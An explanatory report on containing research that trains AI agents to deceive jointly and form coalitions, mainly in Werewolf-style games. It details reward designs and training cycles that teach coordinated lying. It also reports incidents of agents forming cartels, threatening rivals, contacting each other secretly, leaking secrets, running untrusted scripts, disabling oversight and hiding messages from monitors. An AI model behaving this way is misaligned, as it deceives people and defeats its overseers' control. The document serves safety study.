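# Containing research that trains AI agents to deceive together and form coalitions

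## What the research is and what containment has to hold

Some AI researchers train groups of AI agents to deceive others together and to form alliances. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages or running code. Much of this training uses party games about hidden identities. Some of it is meant to help study or detect deception among AI systems, and some is meant only to make agents better at working in groups. The same skills could enable fraud or manipulation outside the research setting. Containment is the set of measures that keep a dangerous capability, and anything that would let others reproduce it, inside that setting.

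The game of Werewolf shows the behaviour on a small scale. In this social deduction game, some players hide their role and the others try to identify them. In a nine-player game, three players are werewolves and know who the others are. The other six, the villagers, know only their own role, though some have powers. The Seer learns each night whether one chosen player is a werewolf, and the Witch has one potion to save a player and one to kill a player. Each night the werewolves pick a victim, and each day everybody talks and then votes one player out.

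*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a record of one such game. Experienced human players took the three werewolf seats, and six copies of an AI model played the villagers. On the first night the werewolves attacked Player 7, one of their own, and the Witch used her antidote to save Player 7. In the morning Player 4, the real Seer, claimed the role in a few words. Player 7 then claimed to be the Seer too, and vouched for the Witch. Player 2, a werewolf posing as a villager, praised Player 7's calm and confident manner. Player 3, the remaining werewolf, added that Player 4 had said too little for a real Seer. The players voted Player 4 out by six votes to three, and three of the six votes came from AI villagers.

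The werewolves form a coalition, a group that acts together for a shared advantage, openly or secretly. The liars in this game were people, but AI models learn the same trick. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single model play every seat and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. Winners earned a reward of 1 and losers 0, and players eliminated early lost a quarter of the reward. In one sample speech, an AI werewolf compares two other players and tells the table that Player 7, who is also a werewolf, is the more believable. No part of the reward was specifically for lying or helping allies, but the model was first trained to imitate games between human experts, so it may well have copied the trick from them.

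### When a false claim is deception

Six players voted for a false story in that first game, and only three of them were deceiving anybody. Saying why takes a definition. Deception means intentionally causing another party to accept a false proposition that the deceiver does not itself act on as true. This follows an account that Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors worked out for AI systems, and it is functional in the sense that it refers only to what agents do. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

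1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about φ;
3. S does not believe φ.

"Belief" and "intention" each have a behavioural test. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome was its reason for acting as it did, so that it would have been content with a different action if the outcome had been certain anyway.

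Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. The target sees this move, then decides whether to attack. Attacking benefits the target only if the signaller is weak. The signaller scores 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

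Suppose the target attacks whenever it sees a retreat. A weak signaller then earns 1 by retreating honestly and 2 by defending, so it defends. The target still does best not to attack when it sees a defence, because nine in ten signallers are strong. All three conditions hold when φ is "the signaller is strong" and the signaller is weak. First, the target falsely believes φ, because it acts as it would if it had observed strength and would have attacked if it had observed weakness. Second, the signaller intended its defence to prevent the attack, because it would retreat honestly and earn 3 if the target's decision were fixed at "don't attack". Third, the signaller does not believe φ, because it observed its own weakness and defended anyway.

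Oddly, a strong signaller that would defend whether or not it was strong also fails the test for "believing" that it is strong, because its behaviour does not depend on its strength. This is not a problem here, since the target's belief is then true. But it means the test measures whether an agent uses a piece of information, which is slightly different from whether the agent has it.

In the Werewolf game, let φ be "Player 7 is the Seer". The Witch voted as she would have if she had proof of φ, and she would presumably have voted against Player 7 if she had seen that player's card. The AI villagers' behavior the next day supports this, since they changed their minds and voted Player 7 out. Player 7 did not act as if φ were true, because Player 7 spent the night choosing victims with the other werewolves, which no Seer does. As for intention, Player 7 would have had little reason to make such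 a risky claim if the villagers had been certain to remove Player 4 anyway. Players 2 and 3 meet the conditions in the same way, and they fitted their speeches to Player 7's story. The three therefore committed coordinated deception, which means that two or more agents fit their statements or actions together to mislead a third party. The night attack on Player 7 was also part of this deception, although it involved no statements.

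*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) borrows a definition of deception from the study of animal signals, which requires that the signaller benefit from the receiver's response but not that it intend to deceive. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which the receiver's belief must differ from the signaller's but need not be false. Both definitions agree with Ward's about the werewolves, but unlike Ward's they exclude cases where an agent misleads somebody and gains nothing by it. Ward's broader definition seems better for containment, because a victim loses as much whether or not the deceiver benefits.

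Applying any of this to a language model is harder than applying it to a war game with two moves. Sahbane and colleagues' program checks every possible setting of the game, which they expect to become unmanageable in realistic games. It is also unclear what, if anything, a language model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily changes a model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran guessing games and simulated stock trading with two families of models and found that behaviour can look deceptive without the mechanism that researchers had proposed for it. Other interventions in the same work gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference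 for a misleading answer. A transcript of an apparent lie is therefore weak evidence of deception until someone has varied the circumstances and observed what the model does.

Error is easier to distinguish from deception. Player 1, an AI villager with the role of Guard, argued at length that Player 7 was the Seer. The claim was false and helped defeat the real Seer, but Player 1 acted on it as true, so condition 3 fails. The real Seer, Player 4, seems to have made a mistake too. According to the log, it checked Player 8 during the night but reported on Player 9 in the morning. Unless the log is wrong, the model lost track of which player it had checked. For cases where a false signal could be either a mistake or deception, *AI Deception* suggests three observable signs of deception: the signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it demonstrably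 influences the receiver.

Persuasion is influence on another party's beliefs or decisions, and it can be perfectly honest. Player 9, another AI villager, noticed a suspicious turn of phrase in Player 7's speech and used it to argue, correctly, that Player 7 was most likely a werewolf. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trains and measures "social influence", which includes steering votes, separately from "social reading", which means inferring hidden roles from what others say and do. Neither skill is deception by itself. Confusing influence with deception can make training fail, as the second game of Sahbane and colleagues shows. The signaller in that game can earn reward only by influencing the target's decision. An honest report usually earns reward, but in about one game in ten a misleading one earns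 more. The agent couldn't learn anything when training cut off all its influence on the target, but it became an honest informant when a filter rejected only deceptive strategies.

### Teamwork, coalitions and collusion

Coordination is no more suspect than persuasion. When the villagers united on the second day to remove Player 7, they formed an open coalition and misled no one. The werewolves' coalition was secret and deceptive, but the rules allowed it. Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or that the people responsible for the agents did not permit. It does not require lying. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites the German petrol market, where drivers paid more without being deceived. After filling stations there began adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors.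 Hammond and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up together.

| Case | Plants a false belief | Coordinated | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers unite to vote out Player 7 | No | Yes, openly | No |
| Werewolves back Player 7's claim | Yes | Yes, secretly | No, the rules allow it |
| Pricing algorithms keep petrol dear | Not needed | Probably, without messages | Yes |
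| Two office agents confirm each other's false report to a manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agents playing werewolves and the office agents both work together to deceive others. The only difference is that the game's rules permit it, and that permission no longer applies when agents use the skill outside the game. A laboratory can therefore train agents for months without a single case of collusion and still produce agents well suited to it.

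Hammond and colleagues classify collusion as one of three kinds of failure in multi-agent systems. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; in conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and in collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack), and multi-agent security. Deception comes under information asymmetries, and training that rewards deception is a selection pressure. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the seven factors but describes collusion more narrowly, as agents coordinating to get round safety constraints that apply to each agent individually.

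### True statements and silent agreement

Player 3 made the werewolves' case in that vote mostly with true observations: Player 7 had vouched for Player 8, nobody disputed Player 8's claim to be the Witch, and Player 4 had spoken very briefly. Player 3 also falsely claimed to be a villager and to believe Player 7, but even without those claims, the observations would lead a listener towards the wrong Seer. That would still be deception, because none of the three conditions requires a false statement. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites work in which language models shifted the interpretation of legislation by careful phrasing while staying literally accurate.

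Allies make the problem worse because each can say something true that misleads when combined with what the other says. A monitor that fact-checks single sentences will pass both statements. Training can also encourage deception that passes such checks. To reduce hallucinations, Ye and colleagues used an outside model to mark speeches as desirable when they contradicted no observable fact of the game. For an agent playing a werewolf, this filter favours misleading speech that nobody can refute from the record.

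The other hard case is a pair of agents that tell matching lies without having exchanged messages. This is quite possible in the set-up of Jiang and colleagues, where one model writes every player's speech and all players speak at the same moment in each turn. Two werewolves could tell the same false story without either having read the other's. Hammond and colleagues note that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through messages, and that correlation alone does not show that agents are working together.

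A reasonable way to decide is to extend the behavioural test by changing what one agent does, or what the other can expect of it, and seeing whether the other's lie changes. If each agent would tell the same lie whatever its partner did, the two deceptions are separate but have a common source. If the lie depends on the partner's expected support, the agents have fitted their behaviour together, even if they never communicate. Joint training complicates matters because it can fit their behaviour together in advance. A lie that works only when an ally repeats it earns reward only in games where the ally did. It seems right to call that coordinated deception too. Cutting the channel between the agents would not have stopped the matching lies in either version.

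### Who does this research, and why

Few of these researchers aim to build deceptive agents. Zhang and colleagues, at Peking University, Alibaba and the University of Illinois Chicago, study how reinforcement learning changes the social behaviour of language models. But the hidden adversaries in their games earn reward for surviving, misleading the group or causing the group to decide wrongly, depending on the game. Jiang and colleagues, at Microsoft and three American universities, want AI systems that can collaborate with people and coordinate teams. They use Werewolf and two-person conversations with opposed goals, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a price. Ye and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, present Werewolf as a test bed for agents that combine language with decisions, and expect their method to apply to negotiation and debate.

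Some defensive research tries to measure and reduce deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure of deception based on how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth. The measure agreed with human judgments better than four earlier ones did, and training against it made models deceive less. Other researchers test oversight. Many schemes for supervising AI have one system check another, which fails if the two cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and co-authors in which one language model hid messages for another inside innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4, by now an old model, got its messages through undetected 26 percent of the time without any training for the task. Starace and colleagues justify such research by comparing it to medicine,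 where developing an antiviral drug requires studying viruses.

Starace and colleagues, who propose a four-level risk grading for deception research, also call such research inherently dual-use, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A game character that wins a player's trust can draw out personal details, and the same technique could be used for extortion. Persuasion designed to sell in-game purchases resembles the persuasion used in financial fraud. As support, they cite their own earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39 percent of which gave no formal definition of deception. The review found that harmless and harmful uses shared training methods and objectives. This makes misuse plausible, but it does not show that an agent trained on a game can commit fraud.

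The stated purpose of the research matters for containment because a rule about "deception research" might never reach a team that says it studies social intelligence, even though that team's agents practise lying together thousands of times.

### Four things that can leave the laboratory

Ye and colleagues write that deceptive skills like their model's should stay confined to gaming contexts. In the same passage, they say they will release the model openly, for research use only. A licence can limit the permitted uses of a model, but it cannot keep the model's skills confined to games. Four things can escape containment, by different routes. To trace them, suppose that trained agents had also taken the three werewolf seats in the opening example.

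One thing containment has to hold is what the agents do while they run. In the game, an agent can only speak, vote and use its role's powers. With an email account, it could also vouch for an accomplice to someone who never agreed to play. The usual barrier is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Sandboxes can also have deliberate openings. In the tournaments of Ye and colleagues, the agents played with 14 experienced human players, so their words reached people by design.

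Containment also has to hold the trained model. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and whoever copies them has the model. Even if the sandbox works perfectly and no werewolf ever sends a message outside, an employee who takes home a copy of the weights could run the same agents with new instructions to vouch for an investment scheme and deceive its customers as they deceived the villagers. How much of their skill would carry over to the new setting is an empirical question, but the sandbox has no effect on it.

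Securing a model's weights does not contain the method or data used to train it. Ye and colleagues collected 331 games of Werewolf from 17 expert players, who wrote down the reasoning behind their moves, and added guides that include advice on how a werewolf can impersonate the Seer. Jiang and colleagues then trained on a Werewolf dataset that they credit to "Ye et al. (2025)", apparently the same one. They worked at other institutions, used a much smaller model, and reported a set-up with eight graphics processors. Ordinary scientific sharing thus let a second group train its own AI werewolves without the first group's weights.

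The last is habits carried into later models. Developers often build a new model on an existing one, or train it on text that earlier models wrote. If the werewolf model or its transcripts go into that process, a readiness to back up an ally's false story could turn up in an office assistant years later, even if no files ever leak. The evidence is indirect. Starace and colleagues report an experiment by Hubinger and co-authors, who planted deceptive behaviours with a hidden trigger in language models and then applied standard safety training. The behaviours survived, and in some cases the training taught the models to hide them better. A skill learned in a game may fade more easily than a deliberately planted behaviour, but a laboratory that reuses its werewolf model can't count on later safety training to remove it.

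## How agents are trained to deceive together, and how far the behaviour transfers

The harm that an escaped Werewolf model could do depends on transfer, which is when behaviour learned in one setting appears in another. The trained model would transfer if it still backed up an ally's false stories outside the game. The training method can also transfer, when someone applies it to another model or task. A fraudster could profit from the method even if the original model were useless outside Werewolf. Published experiments show fairly clearly that such methods work on more than one model, but they offer very little evidence on whether a model trained to lie in a game also lies more elsewhere.

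### Training both sides of a game

An early agent of this kind was Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how one part of Cicero chose its intended moves and another then wrote messages to match. This division suits Diplomacy because the number of possible moves is finite, whereas the decisive moves in Werewolf are speeches, which nobody can list in full.

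Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried a Cicero-like agent in Werewolf. It chose from 13 options they wrote in advance, such as claiming to be the Seer or not revealing a role. Their own method instead takes the options from speeches that a language model produces, so the list can change as the agent improves. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and a seven-player game with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor who can protect one player each night, and three ordinary villagers. Training repeats a cycle of three stages.

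In the first stage, strategy clustering, the model plays against itself in all roles. Whenever a player has to speak, the model drafts several speeches with different strategies and delivers one at random. A second model converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups drafts with similar meanings into a small set of strategies. One group might contain the drafts that falsely claim to be the Seer.

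The next stage solves the simplified game in which players pick from this menu. It uses counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique known from poker programs, which keeps a running score for every option *a* in every situation:

Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + u(a) − u(σₜ)

Here σₜ is the players' current mixture of options, u(σₜ) is the payoff it yields, and u(a) is the payoff if this player had chosen *a* while everyone else kept to their strategies. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a werewolf's current mixture wins half the time from some position, and claiming to be the Seer would have won 60 percent of the time. The regret for that claim rises by 0.1, and the werewolf will then make the claim more often. Over many simulated games, the mixture should approach a strategy that opponents cannot easily exploit.

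The last stage, preference tuning, trains the language model on this strategy. Each draft from the first stage belongs to a group whose regret is now known, so drafts for the same situation can be paired as better and worse speeches. Training on these pairs changes the model's weights to make the better speech more likely. Xu and colleagues write that they prefer drafts with lower regret, which looks like a slip or an unexplained change of sign, since high regret in their formula marks an option that would have done better. The tuned model then drafts new speeches, and the cycle repeats.

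At first, one group of the werewolves' speeches consisted of accidental admissions that they were werewolves. Over three cycles, these confessions disappeared and new groups of speeches formed. In one, a werewolf posed as the Seer and invented the results of its checks. In another, a werewolf defended its teammate and turned suspicion on somebody else. This second tactic is a basic part of coordinated deception, and the method produced it without a list of tactics to copy. The villagers also learned to coordinate, and the Seer began asking all of them to vote against the same strong suspect.

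Xu and colleagues measured progress by having each version play 100 games against the final one. The werewolves' win rate rose from 54 to 63 to 73 percent, and the villagers' from 18 to 23 to 27 percent. Four other designs won between 58 and 69 percent of their games as werewolves against the same villagers, with the Cicero-like agent at 66 percent. Most margins of error are about ten points either way, so the final version's four-point lead over the best rival is weak evidence that it plays better. The improvement in every cycle on both sides is stronger evidence of progress. But the game favours werewolves, and a model that only followed a prompt already won more than half its games in that role.

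Training an agent to play both sides complicates containment. Xu and colleagues suggest that their agent could help identify deceptive content, a task that suits the skills it uses as a villager. But the same language model apparently plays every role, so anyone given the agent to detect deception would also get its ability to deceive as a werewolf.

### Rewarding influence instead of victory

Zhang and colleagues first tried a simpler approach, which mostly failed. They trained one player at a time among fixed models and gave it a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden evil minority tries to make the group's missions fail, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. Winning depends on many speeches and votes and on other players' mistakes, so it is hard to tell from the result which sentence helped.

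The exception in Avalon was the Assassin, an evil player who can still win at the end by identifying one particular good player. An agent trained only in this role improved steadily and learned to say very little before its final guess. The Minion, whose success depends on concealment, persuasion and coordination, did not improve in this way.

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded influence directly. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter game, the trained agent played a Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins with the Werewolf's team. The agent chose an innocent player to blame, and its reward depended on how far the other players' votes concentrated on that player and stayed away from the Werewolf. This is the clearest case in the work of training an agent to mislead a group for an ally's benefit. However, the Werewolf was a fixed model, so only the Minion learned and the two could not adapt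 to each other.

| Model playing the Minion | Votes for the chosen scapegoat | Votes kept off the Werewolf | Wins for the Werewolf's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

The figures compare the beginning and end of training and appear to be percentage points. All five models improved, but by very different amounts. Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-14B gained less than a smaller model from the same family. Even four repeated runs with Qwen2.5-7B varied widely, raising votes for the scapegoat by between 7.0 and 26.3 points. A developer who sees a small effect in one model therefore cannot assume that the same procedure will have a small effect in another.

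The most impressive results come from training a whole side at once. One model plays all the players on a side, each with only that player's private information, and earns a combined reward:

reward = λ₁ × reading + λ₂ × influence + λ₃ × events − λ₄ × format errors − λ₅ × leaks

"Reading" measures how well a player's private list of suspects matches the truth. "Influence" measures how far other players' later decisions move in the direction the agent intended. "Events" are intermediate successes such as protecting a teammate, and "leaks" are public disclosures of information the player should keep secret. The weights λ determine how much each term counts, and winning itself adds no reward. The training algorithm runs a group of comparable games and subtracts the group's average reward from each game's reward. It then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in games that scored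 above the average.

The reading term matters because trying to influence other players without reading them can backfire. In a separate test without training, Zhang and colleagues instructed villagers running on Qwen3-4B to plan how they would sway the others, and the villagers' win rate fell from 21 to 12 percent. It rose to 34 percent when the villagers also had to keep track of whom they suspected.

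With the combined reward, the villagers' win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10 percent to at least 95 percent. However, villagers do not need to deceive anyone. In Avalon, the win rate rose from almost zero to between 65 and 75 percent, but Zhang and colleagues do not specify which side they trained. These large gains are evidence that reinforcement learning can teach teamwork and persuasion, but not direct evidence that it can teach a pair of werewolves to lie together.

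To train the werewolves instead, a developer would mainly have to switch the definition of the influence term. Zhang and colleagues already define it for werewolves, as a measure of how much innocent players suspect one another or avoid voting for a werewolf. The penalty for leaks would then discourage a werewolf from exposing its partner.

### How untrained agents lie

Ordinary language models also mislead others when a game rewards it, so not everything a trained agent does can be attributed to its training. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us in which every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024. Impostors secretly kill crewmates, who try to finish a set of tasks and vote the impostors out. Each game had four to eight players, including up to three impostors. The agents received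 their roles, objectives and the rules, but no training for the game.

Another language model sorted what the players said in meetings. Of the utterances it marked as deceptive, 91.2 percent were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads but is technically true. For example, an impostor might say it was near a room earlier but didn't really see what happened. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2 percent and concealment 0.7 percent, and the rest were missing or unclear. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but no form of deception had a statistically significant link to winning. Impostors won most games, probably because hiding is easier than organising a majority.

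The 91.2 percent figure for equivocation probably includes a lot of ordinary vagueness, because a classifier can hardly tell from the wording whether a remark is meant to mislead. Equivocation also dominated in the breakdown by role, which includes crewmates, who have little reason to deceive. The classification also treats every utterance separately, so it cannot show whether two impostors supported each other's stories. Still, training may help explain the contrast with the werewolves of Xu and colleagues, which went from hiding their role, or blurting it out, to inventing evidence and defending each other. The games and models also differ, which could explain the contrast too.

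Newer models can lie much more boldly without special training. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into groups of five that played six economic games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then made its actual move, which did not have to match the announcement.

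How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept its word in one game and broke it 61.9 percent of the time in another. The rates ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 10.2 to 98.6 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. In the games where models broke their word most often, more than 90 percent of the breaches followed the agent's private plan, so the agent had stated in advance an action that differed from its announcement. The plans are limited evidence of intention because they are themselves generated text, as Shi and colleagues point out. The prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

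An agent that breaks its announcement is not necessarily trying to exploit anybody. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' cost. Everyone scores 3 if all order cheaply and 2 if all order expensively. The GPT agents typically announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and ended up with 2 each. The Llama agents announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones. They broke their word 98.4 percent of the time, but they averaged 2.99 and all did better than the GPT agents.

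Mixed groups were less harmonious. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents scored an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent seems to have treated announcements of cheap orders as promises, and it paid for the others' meals. When it heard all the announcements before making its own, its score fell to −0.10. Each Claude agent gains from an expensive order whatever the other three do, so the result can be explained without an alliance, even though it looks like a coalition of four against one.

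Repeating a game reduced the lying in some cases. When five Claude agents played the Diner's Dilemma together, all of them broke their word in the first round and only 6 percent did so in the second. Shi and colleagues warn against using any of their rates as estimates for deployed systems. For containment, the results show that a laboratory has to test a model before training it, because otherwise it can't know what the training added.

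### New opponents, new tasks and people

Zhang and colleagues tested their trained villagers against unfamiliar opponents. The villagers played 100 nine-player games against each of nine other models in the werewolf seats, and their win rates ranged from 72 percent against Kimi-K2.5 to 96 percent against Qwen3-4B. Their skill was therefore not limited to exploiting one opponent's weaknesses. But the transfer was narrow, because the rules and roles stayed the same. The result also concerns the villagers, whose task is to identify liars.

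In the Minion experiment, training made models from three families (Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek) better at shielding the Werewolf, but each model had to be trained separately. The experiment does not show that a model trained as the Minion in One Night Werewolf could shield an accomplice in a different game, let alone in an office.

Neither research team reports testing a trained agent outside social deduction games. A simple test would be to give a werewolf model some office work, have another agent file a false report, and check whether the model confirms it more often than it did before training. Xu and colleagues write that their system does not directly transfer to broader applications without additional safeguards, but they report no experiment on this. They also expect their method to extend to other complex decisions that involve free-form language. Both statements could be true, since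 the first is about the system and the second is about the method.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure needs a simulation in which other agents' responses are easy to measure. They propose using it for tutors that correct misconceptions and assistants that help teams agree. But the procedure could also reward a swindler for obtaining a payment, which is as easy to measure as a corrected answer from a tutor's student. Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that rewards for influence also account for truthfulness, consent and the user's autonomy, though these restrictions protect people only if whoever reuses the method keeps them.

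The effect on people is harder to infer. The agents in these experiments influenced other language models, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that success against models does not establish success against people. Their measurements also don't show why the other agents followed. The cause could be good arguments, repetition, a confident tone or a quirk of the target model, and a tactic that exploits such a quirk would not work on a person.

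Zhang and colleagues also had evaluators rate complete games on a scale from 1 to 5. The overall rating rose from 1.43 before training to 2.52 after. The rating for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which was not statistically significant, and the trained agents still made repetitive accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. The evaluators read transcripts of villagers' games, and the agents never tried to persuade them. It is unclear whether all the evaluators were people. The paper describes invited human participants, but one of its checks excludes games in which an opponent came from the same model family as "the evaluator". The manuscript also seems unfinished, since Zhang and colleagues call one of their training curves a placeholder.

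Results in Werewolf could also understate how well an agent would deceive people outside the game. Werewolf players know that some of the others are lying and listen accordingly. Even the experienced human players who faced AI werewolves in the tournaments of Ye and colleagues had agreed to play a game about lying. The customers of a fake investment scheme have no such warning, so an agent that wins few games might still deceive them easily.

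### Side effects of other training

Better evidence that bad behaviour can spread between settings comes from training unrelated to party games. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. Emergent misalignment means that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces misbehaviour in many other areas. The broad effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

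That last result might be reassuring for games. The rules permit a werewolf to lie, much as a security class permits insecure code, so a model may learn to lie only where lying is allowed. But the analogy is untested, and the insecure-code experiment did not involve groups of agents.

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending machine businesses, is more directly relevant to coalitions. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds there. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to make Claude resist adversarial agents. When Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

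If Anthropic's explanation is right, training agents in a competitive setting not to be exploited may be enough to produce cartels, even if nobody trains them to deceive. But Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, is passing on the company's account and describes no independent test of it. Because both kinds of training were removed together, it is unclear which was responsible, and other differences between Claude models may have contributed. The behaviour also transferred only a modest distance from training, since some of the suspected training was about business and the misbehaviour appeared in a business simulation.

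OpenAI has proposed a similar explanation for the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how agents meant to work independently found one another on a secret message board. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that an important role was played by subagent training, which teaches an agent to work under another that divides up a large task and assigns the parts. Deferring to other agents is useful in a permitted team, but OpenAI's hypothesis is that the agents carried this habit into a setting where they should have worked alone.

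Another explanation requires less transfer. According to an account on the Dwarkesh Podcast, talking to other agents and using the internet helped an OpenAI model score higher during training. If so, training may have rewarded the forbidden contact itself, and the agents may simply have kept doing what had worked. Developers would then first need to close the channel or stop rewarding its use. The habit could also have come from permitted teamwork, either instead or as well, in which case developers would need to teach agents when teamwork is allowed.

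OpenAI's claim that teamwork training taught the agents to defer to one another remains a hypothesis. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. Records of what agents did and wrote can show that they deferred to one another, but not which part of their training taught them to. Testing that would require training a comparable model without the subagent exercises and putting it in the same situation.

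Anderson would be less worried if OpenAI's explanation were right than if agents were discovering that collusion is generally useful. He also notes that Anthropic's agents coordinated without permission in British government tests, and that Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training. OpenAI's explanation would look weaker if a developer that doesn't use such training saw the same behaviour.

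### Pressure from a group of agents

A coordinated group can also change the behaviour of agents outside it. The company AE Studio tested this at an internal hackathon inspired by the Hugging Face incident, according to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*. Coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping a token, a kind of digital key, secret. They could get the solution from a forum with 24 other agents, but only after posting the token and running an untrusted installation script.

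The agents gave away the token in 15 percent of 181 trials and ran the script in 24 percent. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2 percent and 0 percent. Some agents were told that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of those, 34 percent ran the script, compared with 19 percent of agents who were not told this.

The results varied greatly between models. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The overall percentages therefore depend on which models AE Studio included. In another 49 runs, the instructions did not mention the forum. Agents opened it in 80 percent of these runs and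 signed up in 59 percent, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

The experiment may not show that 24 agents are more persuasive than one. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the ordinary forum also demanded the token. If it did not, the difference could come mainly from the demand rather than from the number of agents making it. A fairer comparison would have a single agent make the same offer. The swarm's offer was also not itself a lie, because the forum did contain the solution. AE Studio's tests are thus evidence that agents will break security rules in exchange for help, but weaker evidence about coordinated deception. Anderson cites more direct work on groups by Shen and co-authors, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

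Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave away the token, and 15 of the 117 that ran the script, told their users without being asked. (These counts are too high for the 181 trials alone, so they must include other runs.) When asked directly, all 43 admitted giving away the token and 109 of the 117 admitted running the script. Asking is therefore an easy and useful check on agents like these, but it would be much less reliable with agents that have learned to support each other's false stories.

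## Whether the capability should be created at all

Agents that can deceive as a group are dangerous if they escape, so anyone who wants to train them needs a good reason. The argument for doing it under controlled conditions has four premises:

1. Capable models already deceive without anyone training them to.
2. Developing detectors and remedies requires working examples of deception.
3. Researchers can contain the examples they create.
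4. The knowledge gained outweighs the added risk.

The first two premises are in tension, because if capable models deceive anyway, researchers can study those models and have less need to build others. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from Anthropic, offers a possible answer. A model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait so they can study that trait. Models that deceive very well will evade detection, so the proposal recommends starting with models known to be deceptive because they were designed to be, and using the smallest ones that can show the problem.

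### Would group deception appear anyway?

Starace and colleagues argue that deception emerges as AI models become more capable. They cite Hagendorff's finding that advanced language models could induce false beliefs in others while earlier models could not, and tests by Meinke and co-authors in which five leading models of 2024 deceived strategically, for instance by disabling oversight or slipping subtle errors into their work. On this view, restricting research would not prevent deceptive AI and would leave the field unprepared for it.

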